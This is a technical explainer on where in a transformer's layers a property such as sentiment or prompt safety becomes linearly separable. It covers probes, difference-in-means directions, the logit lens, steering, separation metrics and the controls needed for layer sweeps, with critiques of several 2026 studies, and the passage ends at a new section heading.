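# Where in a transformer's depth a property becomes separable and fits in one direction

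## Layers, hidden states and directions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. Each layer passes a set of long lists of numbers to the next. For many properties of the text, such as whether a film review is favourable, a weighted sum of these numbers separates texts that have the property from texts that don't. This works well at some layers and badly at others, so anyone who wants to monitor a model for a property, or change its behaviour by editing these numbers, has to choose a layer, and the choice affects what they find.

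### One sentence through the model

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, wrote short film reviews from a template. A review might read "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The natural next word is one like "great", or one like "terrible" if "horrible" and "hated" replace "incredible" and "enjoyed".

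The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each token's vector in a table. A vector here is a list of numbers (2,304 in Gemma-2-2B). At this stage, the vector for "is" contains no information about the rest of the review.

Each layer then does two things. Its attention block moves information between positions. For the token at position *i*, the block computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, passes the vectors at those positions through a learned matrix, and adds the results up in proportion to the weights. A layer has several such mechanisms, called attention heads, side by side. The feed-forward block works on each position alone: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (each of these is a "neuron"), and multiplies by a second matrix. Both blocks add their output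 to the vector that was already there. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h^{\text{mid}}_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h^{\text{mid}}_\ell + \text{FFN}_\ell(h^{\text{mid}}_\ell)$$

where the attention term also draws on the vectors at earlier positions.

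*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made "residual stream" the standard name for a token's running vector. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, $h_\ell$. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. "Great" gets the highest score if the last hidden state points far enough towards its vector in the unembedding matrix.

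*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that blocks pass information between layers and positions only through the hidden states. Whatever a late layer uses about the review therefore has to come through the hidden states below it, which is why researchers look there. Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, information stays in the stream until another block cancels it. The stream is crowded, since in a 50-layer model the layers before layer 25 have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear out what earlier layers wrote, so a property that is easy to read in the middle layers may be harder to read in the last ones.

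Token position matters as well as depth. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues traced the film-review task to nine attention heads. Some copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb onto the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own, and later heads use the sentiment at all three positions for the final prediction. Someone who looked only at "movie" before the copying heads had run would miss the sentiment they add.

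Researchers often compare models of different sizes by normalised depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B both have a normalised depth of 0.5, but they don't necessarily perform the same function.

### Directions and probes

A hidden state with 2,304 numbers is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. There is no reason to expect any one of those numbers to represent sentiment, because rotating the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would give a model with identical behaviour. Researchers therefore look for a direction, a vector $v$ of length one that can point anywhere in the space. To project a hidden state $h$ onto it, they multiply matching entries and add up the products, $h \cdot v$. If $v$ is a good sentiment direction for some layer, the projections at that layer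 are high for favourable reviews and low for unfavourable ones.

The cheapest way to get such a direction needs only averages. Run a batch of favourable and a batch of unfavourable reviews through the model, average the hidden states of each batch at the chosen layer, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. This is the difference-in-means direction:

$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}$$

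A linear probe is a classifier that computes $w \cdot h + b$ from a review's hidden state $h$ and labels the review favourable if the result is above zero. The researcher fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to labelled reviews, usually by logistic regression, and then tests the probe on reviews not used in training.

Either method gives each review a score. AUROC, a common measure of how well the scores sort the two classes, is the chance that a random favourable review scores above a random unfavourable one. Suppose three favourable reviews score 3, 2 and 0.5, and three unfavourable ones score 1, −1 and −2. Of the nine pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable review, only one is in the wrong order (0.5 against 1), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

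In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference-in-means direction and the logistic-regression weights for the film-review adjectives were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The two methods are not quite interchangeable, though. Tigges and colleagues had GPT-4 label the tokens with the most extreme projections in ordinary web text. Judged by those labels, the logistic-regression direction sorted 89% correctly and the difference-in-means direction 80%.

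Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give a more basic reason for caution. Doubling the first coordinate of every hidden state would also double the first entry of the difference between the averages, but a probe's first weight would have to halve for the probe to give the same answers. The difference between the averages is a displacement in the space, while the probe's weights are a rule for measuring points in it, and the two vectors point in the same direction only under favourable conditions.

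A direction can also show how a property changes with depth. In the first layers of GPT-2 small, the word "doubt" in the sentence "Don't doubt it" projects to the negative side. A few layers later, after attention has brought in information from "don't", it projects to the positive side. Across 27 examples of negation, 78% to 100% of such words switched sides between layers 1 and 10, depending on how Tigges and colleagues computed the direction.

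### The logit lens and steering

A probe needs labels. The logit lens needs none: it applies the model's own unembedding, which normally sees only the last hidden state, to the hidden state of an earlier layer. For the film review, one might apply it at layer 15 and check whether "great" already outscores "terrible". Leaving aside a rescaling step, the gap between the two scores is

$$h_\ell \cdot (u_{\text{great}} - u_{\text{terrible}})$$

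where $u$ stands for a token's vector in the unembedding matrix. So the lens is itself a projection, onto a direction that the vocabulary has fixed in advance. A probe can choose its direction to suit the labels. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points to this difference to explain why the two can disagree about the same hidden state: early in the training of the open model Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's own output reflected it.

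They disagree across layers as well. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) ran the lens on five kinds of simple prompt, such as "The opposite of hot is", in Gemma-2-2B. The lens never produced the right answer from layers 0 to 15, and its accuracy rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. Yet at layer 5, a small nonlinear network trained to correct the hidden state before the unembedding got 91% of sequences like "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" right. The lens's failure to produce the right answer at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks the information.

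Steering, unlike probes and lenses, changes the model's hidden states as it runs, by adding a multiple of a direction $v$: $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$. Tigges and colleagues started from the opening of an enthusiastic review and added increasingly large negative multiples of the sentiment direction at the first layer. The continuations became steadily more hostile but stayed more or less coherent. They were still wary of the method, because a large $\alpha$ can push a hidden state outside the range the model normally produces. A related intervention, ablation, removes a direction by subtracting the hidden state's projection onto it.

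### The linear representation hypothesis

These tools are based on the idea that neural networks represent many properties of their input as directions. The idea goes back to work on word vectors in 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the name "linear representation hypothesis".

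They also gave reasons to expect properties to lie along directions. A typical layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a neuron can detect a property in one step if it lies along a direction, but would need several steps otherwise. The number of properties can also exceed the number of dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. If a model uses these, the properties interfere with each other, so projecting onto the sentiment direction also picks up a little of everything else that is present.

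The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every property a network uses lies along a direction, is false. Days of the week, for example, form a circle. The weak form, that some properties do, is close to impossible to refute. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of this kind has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, property and dataset. Their best illustration is a small transformer that learned the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate. When researchers kept the same model and games but relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99% at layer 4 of 7.

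### Readable, one-dimensional, used

Published work often conflates three questions about a property at a given layer: whether a linear rule can read it there, whether a single direction contains all the readable information about it, and whether the model uses that direction. Answering yes to any one of these questions does not answer the others.

Good probe scores are evidence only that a property can be read from the hidden states, and even that evidence can be misleading. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by, for instance, memorising which words are favourable.

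A probe for a two-way property always returns a single set of weights, so the property always looks as if it fits in one direction. A second probe might still succeed after that direction is deleted, in which case one direction wasn't enough. In a causal version of this test, sentiment was mostly but not wholly one-dimensional. Tigges and colleagues replaced the activity of the nine-head circuit at the adjective and the verb with its activity on a review of the opposite sentiment. This flipped the model's verdict in 97% of cases, compared with 58% when they replaced only the part along the sentiment direction.

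Showing that a model uses a direction requires an intervention. Tigges and colleagues found good evidence that Pythia-2.8B uses its sentiment direction. When they ablated it at every layer and token, accuracy on a set of real reviews that the model had classified perfectly fell to 62%, where chance is 50%. Ablating random directions had almost no effect.

Other properties can be decoded from directions that the model does not seem to need for its task. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could estimate how many brackets were open at each point, but ablating the directions it had found did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking only the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs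 by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random link. However, further interventions inside the attention block suggested that it uses the bracket count to determine where to attend.

These are tiny models, but the gap also appears in larger ones. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a direction at layer 18 of a Gemma model that shows whether an earlier gain or loss was realised or only on paper. The direction carries over to new prompts, but steering along it does not reliably change the risks the model takes. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that a probe could read OLMo-2-1B's running estimate of a hidden variable, but swapping out the entire hidden state did not move the output as it should have.

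### Do middle layers form and late layers compress?

A common view is that middle layers form a property and late layers hold it in compressed form for the output. These two claims are independent. If properties form in the middle layers, separability should rise until roughly half depth. If late layers compress, hidden states near the top should vary along fewer dimensions, and a single projection should recover more of the information that a full probe can recover.

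There is decent evidence that directions for a property work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues find that, across several studies, probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. One study of six properties, including refusal and truthfulness, got its best results at layer 15 of 28, a normalised depth of 0.54. Tigges and colleagues found that directions trained on templates transferred best to real reviews near the middle, but they called the idea that abstract concepts form there speculative.

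Other results do not fit this pattern well. Billa found that steering factual answers had no effect at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B but worked at layer 22 of 26. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, followed seven concepts through 35 models and found that separation often peaks at several depths, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which a concept forms in a single stage. Lee and colleagues collected representations that are curved rather than compressed into a single direction, such as spirals for numbers, and these turned up most often at the last layer. The mathematical arguments for linear structure apply only to that layer, yet experiments keep finding the clearest directions in earlier layers, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

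## Measuring how well a property separates at each layer

Most claims about where in a network a property forms rest on a layer sweep, in which the researcher fits a separate linear probe at every layer and plots the scores against depth. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers. One of the networks it examined, ResNet-50, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the photographs wrong. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step in between.

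Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so it can't contain more information about the photograph, but a linear rule can use more of that information at later layers. Alain and Bengio's explanation is that the network's final step is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the last layer towards linear separability, and the layers below become more separable as a by-product. A language model learns to predict the next token, which doesn't directly train its last layer to separate, say, harmful requests from harmless ones, so the curve for such a property can peak at any layer.

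### The layer sweep

The researcher starts with two sets of texts that differ in the property and in as little else as possible. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) pairs "How do I build an explosive device at home?" with the same question about a birdhouse. Some properties, such as sycophancy, show up only in what the model writes. For these, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, ran the same prompt under a standing instruction asking for the behaviour and under another asking for its opposite, and kept both replies. Even well-matched texts differ in some words, and a probe may detect only those words.

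Researchers next choose which token positions to use. In most models that generate text, only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text. The main alternative to using the last token alone is to average the hidden states of many tokens. Hundia and colleagues tried three options: the average over the reply, the last token of the reply, and the last token before the reply begins.

This choice can matter a great deal. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, had the open model Qwen3-8B attempt puzzles in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, with 512 attempts per puzzle. They then asked how well a vector for each attempt could tell different solutions apart. Vectors for the final answer alone reached an AUROC of 0.94, and vectors for the whole response only 0.58, probably because responses to the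 same puzzle share most of their wording. (Both figures average over hidden states and the output of a separate embedding model.)

Researchers can also easily record hidden states at the wrong token position. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, wanted hidden states from before the model answered. An early version of their code kept recording after the answer had started, so the data included generated tokens. They fixed the bug and added a test for it.

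The model then processes each text once, and the software saves the hidden state at the chosen position after every layer. A model with $L$ layers gives $L+1$ hidden states, counting the token vectors that enter the first layer. Many papers call those vectors layer 0. Henry leaves them out, so his layer 0 is the output of the first layer, and his layer numbers are one lower than in those papers.

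After saving the hidden states, the researcher fits a probe at each layer on some of the texts and scores it on others. Scoring on separate texts is essential because a linear rule in $d$ dimensions can split up to $d+1$ points into any two groups, unless the points are arranged in some special way. A probe trained on 500 texts with 768-dimensional hidden states can therefore classify every training text correctly even if the labels are random.

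A comparison of layers should keep everything except the layer the same. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It studies Google's Gemma-4-12B, which feeds short slices of raw sound straight into its 48 layers. The researchers probed all 49 hidden states for properties such as pitch, speech sound and the speaker's sex, using the same examples, splits and initial probe weights at every layer. Wherever the task allowed, they kept all of a speaker's recordings on one side of the split, so that a dialect probe, for example, could not succeed by recognising voices. They also repeated every probe with shuffled labels to measure the score it gets when the labels are unrelated to the recordings.

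### What the scores measure

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly. It depends on the probe's threshold and on how common each class is. For example, if 90% of texts are safe, a probe that labels every text safe is 90% accurate. Two common variants deal with this imbalance. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe texts that the probe flags).

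AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. But it is 1 whenever every positive example scores above every negative one, whether the gap between the classes is wide or tiny. For an easy property, the curve is therefore flat at the top, and AUROC can't be used to rank the layers there.

Other measures use the geometry of the hidden states directly. Fisher's linear discriminant, from 1936, looks for the direction $w$ along which the class means are far apart relative to the spread within each class:

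$$J(w) = \frac{\left(w \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0)\right)^2}{w^\top S_W\, w}, \qquad w^* \propto S_W^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means. To compute the within-class scatter matrix $S_W$, we subtract the class mean from each text's hidden state, multiply the resulting vector by its own transpose, and add up the results over all texts. Without $S_W^{-1}$, the best direction would be the difference-in-means direction. The inverse gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class differ a lot. The discriminant can't detect a property that changes the spread of the hidden states but not their mean. It also needs a lot of data, since a scatter matrix in 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate.

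The discriminability index, d′, avoids the matrix. It takes a direction as given, projects the hidden states onto it, and compares the means $m$ and variances $s^2$ of the two sets of projections:

$$d' = \frac{|m_1 - m_0|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_1^2 + s_0^2)}}$$

If the projections in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the means correctly classifies a fraction $\Phi(d'/2)$ of texts, and the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Unlike AUROC, $d'$ keeps growing as the classes move further apart after they stop overlapping.

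Hundia and colleagues computed d′ at every layer along the difference-in-means direction, to choose a layer for steering with little compute. They used the same hidden states to find the direction and to measure d′ along it, which inflates the result. If a layer's 4,096-dimensional hidden states contained only independent noise, and a researcher split 256 texts at random into two classes of 128, the class averages would still differ slightly in every coordinate. The direction between them would combine these chance differences, giving a d′ of about $\sqrt{2 \times 4096 / 128} = 8$. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but the number of those directions can change from layer to layer, and the inflation changes with it. Measuring d′ on held-out texts avoids this inflation.

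Henry's measure, the normalised centroid distance, doesn't involve a projection at all. It divides the distance between the class means by the total spread within the classes:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0)}}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of a class's variances over all coordinates. This is easy to compute, and it has an advantage over in-sample d′: with $n$ texts per class and random labels, $S$ comes out at about $\sqrt{2/n}$ whatever the geometry of the layer, so the noise floor is the same at every depth. The drawback is that the denominator includes spread in directions that have nothing to do with the property. Henry warns that two layers with the same $S$ can differ in how well a linear rule could do.

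Measurements of separation can rank layers in the wrong order. For example, two layers could each have two-dimensional hidden states, with class means that are 1 apart on the first axis and equal on the second.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within-class variance, first axis | 0.04 | 1 |
| Within-class variance, second axis | 25 | 1 |
| Normalised centroid distance | 1/√25.04 = 0.20 | 1/√2 = 0.71 |
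| d′ along the difference in means | 1/√0.04 = 5 | 1/√1 = 1 |
| Accuracy at the midpoint threshold | 99% | 69% |

A linear rule is almost never wrong at layer A and is wrong nearly a third of the time at layer B, even though centroid distance rates layer B's separation more than three times as high. The large variance on layer A's second axis makes its classes look mixed, but a probe can ignore that axis. Real residual streams resemble layer A in this respect because, as Henry notes, a few dimensions account for most of their variance.

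d′ can also mislead, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the class means at layer A are also 1 apart on the second axis. The difference-in-means direction now runs diagonally and picks up the noise on that axis, so d′ along it falls from 5 to 0.40 (58% accuracy). Fisher's direction gives the noisy axis almost no weight, so d′ along it is still 5. A low d′ may therefore mean only that the difference in means is a poor direction at that layer. For ranking layers by separability, the safest of these measures is a fitted probe's score on held-out texts, and held-out d′ is a useful supplement where AUROC stays near 1.

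### Safe and unsafe prompts

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, used a layer sweep to build a safety filter. They tested eight small models. Four were encoders (BERT-base, BGE-base, GTE-large and UAE-Large), which read a text in both directions and turn it into vectors. The other four were decoders (TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B), which generate text.

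For each dataset, they computed Fisher's direction at every layer from 500 training prompts, half safe and half unsafe. They projected 100 validation prompts onto each direction and chose the layer with the highest AUROC. Then they trained a linear probe on that layer's hidden states, using logistic regression or a support vector machine (another way to fit a linear boundary), and tested it on the rest of the dataset. They repeated this with four different splits.

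The filter worked well where a written policy defines what counts as unsafe. With Llama-3.2-3B and logistic regression, F1 was 0.99 for finance, 0.98 for law and 0.93 for education, but only 0.80 to 0.83 for social media. For prompt injection, where a text tries to override the model's instructions, F1 ranged from 0.80 to 0.88 across models. In 16 languages other than English, with 200 training prompts each, Llama-3.2-3B had an F1 between 0.75 and 0.84.

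The hardest dataset was ToxiGen, machine-written hate speech that mostly avoids explicit slurs. Logistic regression reached an F1 of only 0.70 to 0.75 on it. Ermellino and colleagues conclude that a single direction captures only part of subtle harm. However, part of the shortfall comes from the small training set. With 5,000 examples per class instead of 250, F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.78 for UAE-Large, but by only 0.01 for Llama-3.2-3B.

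Ermellino and colleagues also compared probes on two of their eight models with dedicated safety classifiers. The probes on Llama-3.2-3B beat every classifier on every dataset, and the probes on BERT-base did so on every dataset except cybersecurity. In finance, the best of these classifiers, Granite Guardian, had an F1 of 0.88. But each probe was trained on 500 examples from the dataset it was tested on, while the safety classifiers relied on their own general definitions of harm. The comparison shows that a small amount of training data from the target dataset helps a lot, but it is weaker evidence that hidden states are a better place to look for harm.

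The study's method for choosing layers uses the formula $S_W^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, which can't be applied as the paper states it because the within-class scatter matrix $S_W$ has no inverse. With 500 texts in two classes, the matrix has rank at most 498, but hidden states have 768 dimensions in BERT-base and 3,072 in Llama-3.2-3B. In BERT-base, the training texts within each class therefore don't vary along at least 270 independent directions. If the class means differ along any of these, $J$ is infinite and the training texts separate perfectly, whatever the labels mean.

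The usual remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance matrix with a simple one, such as a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the result can be inverted. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, recommends shrinkage when there are few samples relative to the number of features, because the plain estimate is then poor. Ermellino and colleagues don't mention shrinkage or any other regularisation, and they don't name their software. If they used scikit-learn, its default solver would have returned a direction even without shrinkage. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.discriminant_analysis.LinearDiscriminantAnalysis*, that solver never computes the covariance matrix. It discards directions with no variation within the classes and works with the rest.

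The study's directions depend on an unstated choice, so another researcher might get different ones. This is a limited problem because Ermellino and colleagues scored the directions on separate validation prompts, and the F1 scores come from probes trained afterwards. But the validation set has only 50 prompts per class, so an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more precise because they use the same prompts, but small differences between neighbouring layers are still mostly noise.

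To check the chosen layer, the researchers trained a probe at every layer and defined a plateau as all layers with a test AUROC within 0.015 of the best. The chosen layer was always on the plateau, but on some datasets this was a weak test because AUROC varied little across most or all layers. For education prompts, BERT-base had an AUROC of 0.97 at every layer, including layer 0, and Llama-3.2-3B had 0.98 or 0.99 at every layer from 9 to 28. ToxiGen was a better test because BERT-base's AUROC rose from 0.73 at layer 0 to 0.79 near the top.

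The paper also omits the token position, which the layer-0 scores may help identify. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.62 at layer 0 on education prompts, about what one might expect from the last token alone, before attention has brought in information from the rest of the prompt. BERT-base's score of 0.97 suggests an average over all the tokens. If so, the two curves don't measure quite the same thing.

Ermellino and colleagues also ran what they describe as a causal validation. They took unsafe prompts that the probe had caught, subtracted a multiple $\alpha$ of the probe's own direction $\hat{w} = w / \lVert w \rVert$ from the hidden state $x$, and gave the result back to the same probe. Nearly all the labels flipped from unsafe to safe at $\alpha$ below 4, and random directions had almost no effect. But this follows from the algebra:

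$$w \cdot (x - \alpha \hat{w}) + b = (w \cdot x + b) - \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

The probe's score falls by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$ for every prompt, so each label flips once $\alpha$ exceeds the prompt's distance from the probe's boundary. The same would happen with a probe trained on random labels. A random direction in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to $w$, so moving along it typically changes the score by about 1/28 as much, and half the time it raises the score instead of lowering it. The experiment measures how far the detected prompts lie from the boundary. It provides no evidence that the language model uses the direction, because the edited hidden states were never fed back into the model. Tigges and colleagues' ablation of the sentiment direction does provide such evidence, because they ran the model on the edited hidden states.

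### From a curve to a layer number

Papers tend to summarise a sweep with one layer, but they use different rules to pick it. The onset is the first layer where the score passes a threshold. The peak is the layer with the highest score. A plateau is a range of layers with scores close to the peak. The table applies five rules to Ermellino and colleagues' AUROC scores for Llama-3.2-3B on ToxiGen. These scores rise from 0.55 at layer 0 to 0.83 at layer 13, then stay at 0.80 or above up to layer 28. They are published to two decimals, so some of the table's answers could be off by a layer.

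| Rule | Layer | Normalised depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Onset: first of two layers in a row with AUROC of at least 0.65 | 2 | 0.07 |
| First layer at 95% of the peak score | 8 | 0.29 |
| First layer with 90% of the gain over layer 0 | 10 | 0.36 |
| Peak | 13 | 0.46 |
| Plateau: within 0.015 of the peak | 12–14 and 16 | 0.43–0.57 |

Someone could use this curve to argue that implicit toxicity forms almost immediately or that it forms only about halfway through the network. Two papers that disagree about where a property forms may just be using different rules for deciding when it has formed.

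The layer where a property first counts as separable depends heavily on the threshold, and there is no standard threshold. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses an accuracy of 0.6, while Ghosh and colleagues require an AUROC of 0.65 at two consecutive depths. Henry uses steepness instead, and starts a property's zone where the smoothed curve climbs at more than half its maximum rate for at least two layers.

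Ghosh and colleagues trained probes in five Qwen2.5 models to predict, before the model answered a question, whether ten sampled answers would disagree. Averaged over models and datasets, the onset was at 7% of depth for factual questions and 28% for mathematics. But for the factual questions, a classifier that used only the words of the question usually did as well as the probe at the onset layer, so the early onset isn't evidence that the model had worked anything out by then. The gap between the two kinds of question also depended on the spacing of the measurements. It was 14 percentage points in a first run with five depths, where the onset could only be 25%, 50% or 75%, and 21 points with 21 depths.

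Requiring several high scores in a row protects less against flukes than it would if layers were independent. Each layer adds a little to the same residual stream, so a fluke at one layer tends to carry over to the next. If layers were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would occur at a given layer about once in 8,000 tries. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) simulated a network with 65 stages in which a weak signal first appeared at stage 20. A three-in-a-row rule put the onset at stage 22 when the noise was independent, but at stage 1 when the noise at neighbouring stages had a correlation of 0.9. With the correlated noise, a five-in-a-row rule correctly put it at stage 20.

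Their method for calibrating such a rule would also work for language models. Using Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, they shuffled the labels, kept the same shuffle at every layer, reran the whole sweep many times, and counted how often the rule gave a false onset. The three-in-a-row rule did so in 12–17% of shuffled sweeps and the five-in-a-row rule in 4–7%, against a target of 5%. With the real labels, the score for the property they studied (whether a part of the protein lines a binding pocket) was already above the threshold at the first of 48 blocks, so the onset couldn't distinguish between types of protein. They had planned for this with a second measure, the first layer to reach 90% of the total gain over the first layer's score, which did differ between types.

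The peak accuracy across layers overstates how well a property separates, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to chance. This effect seems to be small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and compared the peak accuracy with the accuracy at a layer chosen on separate data. The peak was higher by 0.001 to 0.019 on average, depending on the task.

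The position of the peak is much less reliable than its height. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that for each property it tested in three models, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 across the layers it compared from three-eighths of the depth upwards. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar curve for one mode of response in a 70-billion-parameter model, in which balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. When a curve is this flat near its peak, a different sample of texts could easily move the peak by ten layers or more.

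Reporting a range of layers as well as the peak shows whether the peak's location is meaningful. Rahul and colleagues list, for each property, the unbroken run of layers around the peak that score at least 95% of the maximum. For pitch, the peak was at layer 4 and the range was layers 3 to 4, so the location is meaningful. Voicing, which is whether the vocal cords are vibrating, peaked at layer 7 with a range of 2 to 13. The speaker's sex peaked at layer 8 with a range of 1 to 33. Even that range understates how widely sex was readable, because the score dipped after layer 33 but was as high as the peak again at the final layer, 48.

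Using a fixed percentage of the peak also has drawbacks. For dialect, the best score was only 0.25, so 5% of the peak is barely more than one standard error, and the narrow range of layers 8 to 10 could be partly noise. Also, chance AUROC is 0.5 rather than 0, so a score of 0.57 is 95% of a peak of 0.60 even though its gain over chance is nearly a third smaller. Measuring the gain over chance or over layer 0 avoids this.

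Sometimes no single layer is best. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) probed Qwen3-1.7B for five properties, including whether the model's answers about obscure subjects were correct. For that property, nearly every layer scored within one standard deviation of the peak, so the paper draws no conclusion about depth from the peak.

Reporting a single layer also leaves out the other peaks that Henry often found. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, texts differing in the order of events separated well around layer 4 and again, more strongly, around layer 12. Across his models, he counted an average of 2.2 peaks per concept. That number depends on how he counted. He merged two neighbouring peaks if the dip between them was shallower than 3% of the curve's maximum, but didn't test whether a deeper dip could be noise.

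## When high probe accuracy says little about a layer

A probe can score close to 100% at a layer where the model has computed nothing about the property. The words alone may predict the label, the two classes may differ in length or format, or the probe may have enough parameters to fit any labels. Each problem needs its own control, and a probe that passes one can still fail the others.

### Two curves that end at 100%

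Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, probed Google's 26-layer Gemma 3 1B for two kinds of sentiment, using hidden states averaged over all tokens. For plain sentiment, the texts were short templates with a positive or negative adjective, 144 for training and 48 for testing, and no adjective appeared in both sets. The probe got every test sentence right at layer 0, where the model has only looked up each token's vector. Accuracy stayed at 100% through most of the network and dipped to 96–98% in the deepest layers. The probe could classify adjectives it hadn't seen in training because words like "glorious" and "wonderful" are different tokens with similar vectors.

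The other property was sentiment after negation, so "not terrible" counts as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. No single word determines the label. A linear probe on averaged token vectors in effect gives each word a score and adds the scores. To get every case right, it would need totals above its threshold for "wonderful" and "not terrible", and below it for "terrible" and "not wonderful". No set of scores can do this, because the two pairs contain the same words and so have equal combined totals. The probe scored 50% at layer 0, then 59%, 64%, 56%, 73%, 88%, 97%, 98% and 100% at layers 1 to 8. With 64 test sentences, the standard error near chance is about 6 points, so the rise is clear only from layer 4.

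Rahul and colleagues used a probe trained on shuffled labels as their control. With two balanced classes, this probe scores 0.50 on average. The table shows both curves with that baseline subtracted, and again with the layer-0 score subtracted instead.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sentiment: accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| minus shuffled-label average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
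| minus layer 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negated sentiment: accuracy | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| minus shuffled-label average | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| minus layer 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

At layer 8, subtracting the shuffled-label baseline from probe accuracy leaves 0.50 for both properties. Subtracting the layer-0 baseline instead shows that the first eight layers make negated sentiment linearly readable but add nothing measurable for plain sentiment. The model may still process plain sentiment in those layers without affecting the probe's score. Accuracy is already 100% at layer 0, so it can't rise, and a probe on averaged hidden states can't detect the movement of sentiment from one token to another that Tigges and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

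### Words that give the label away

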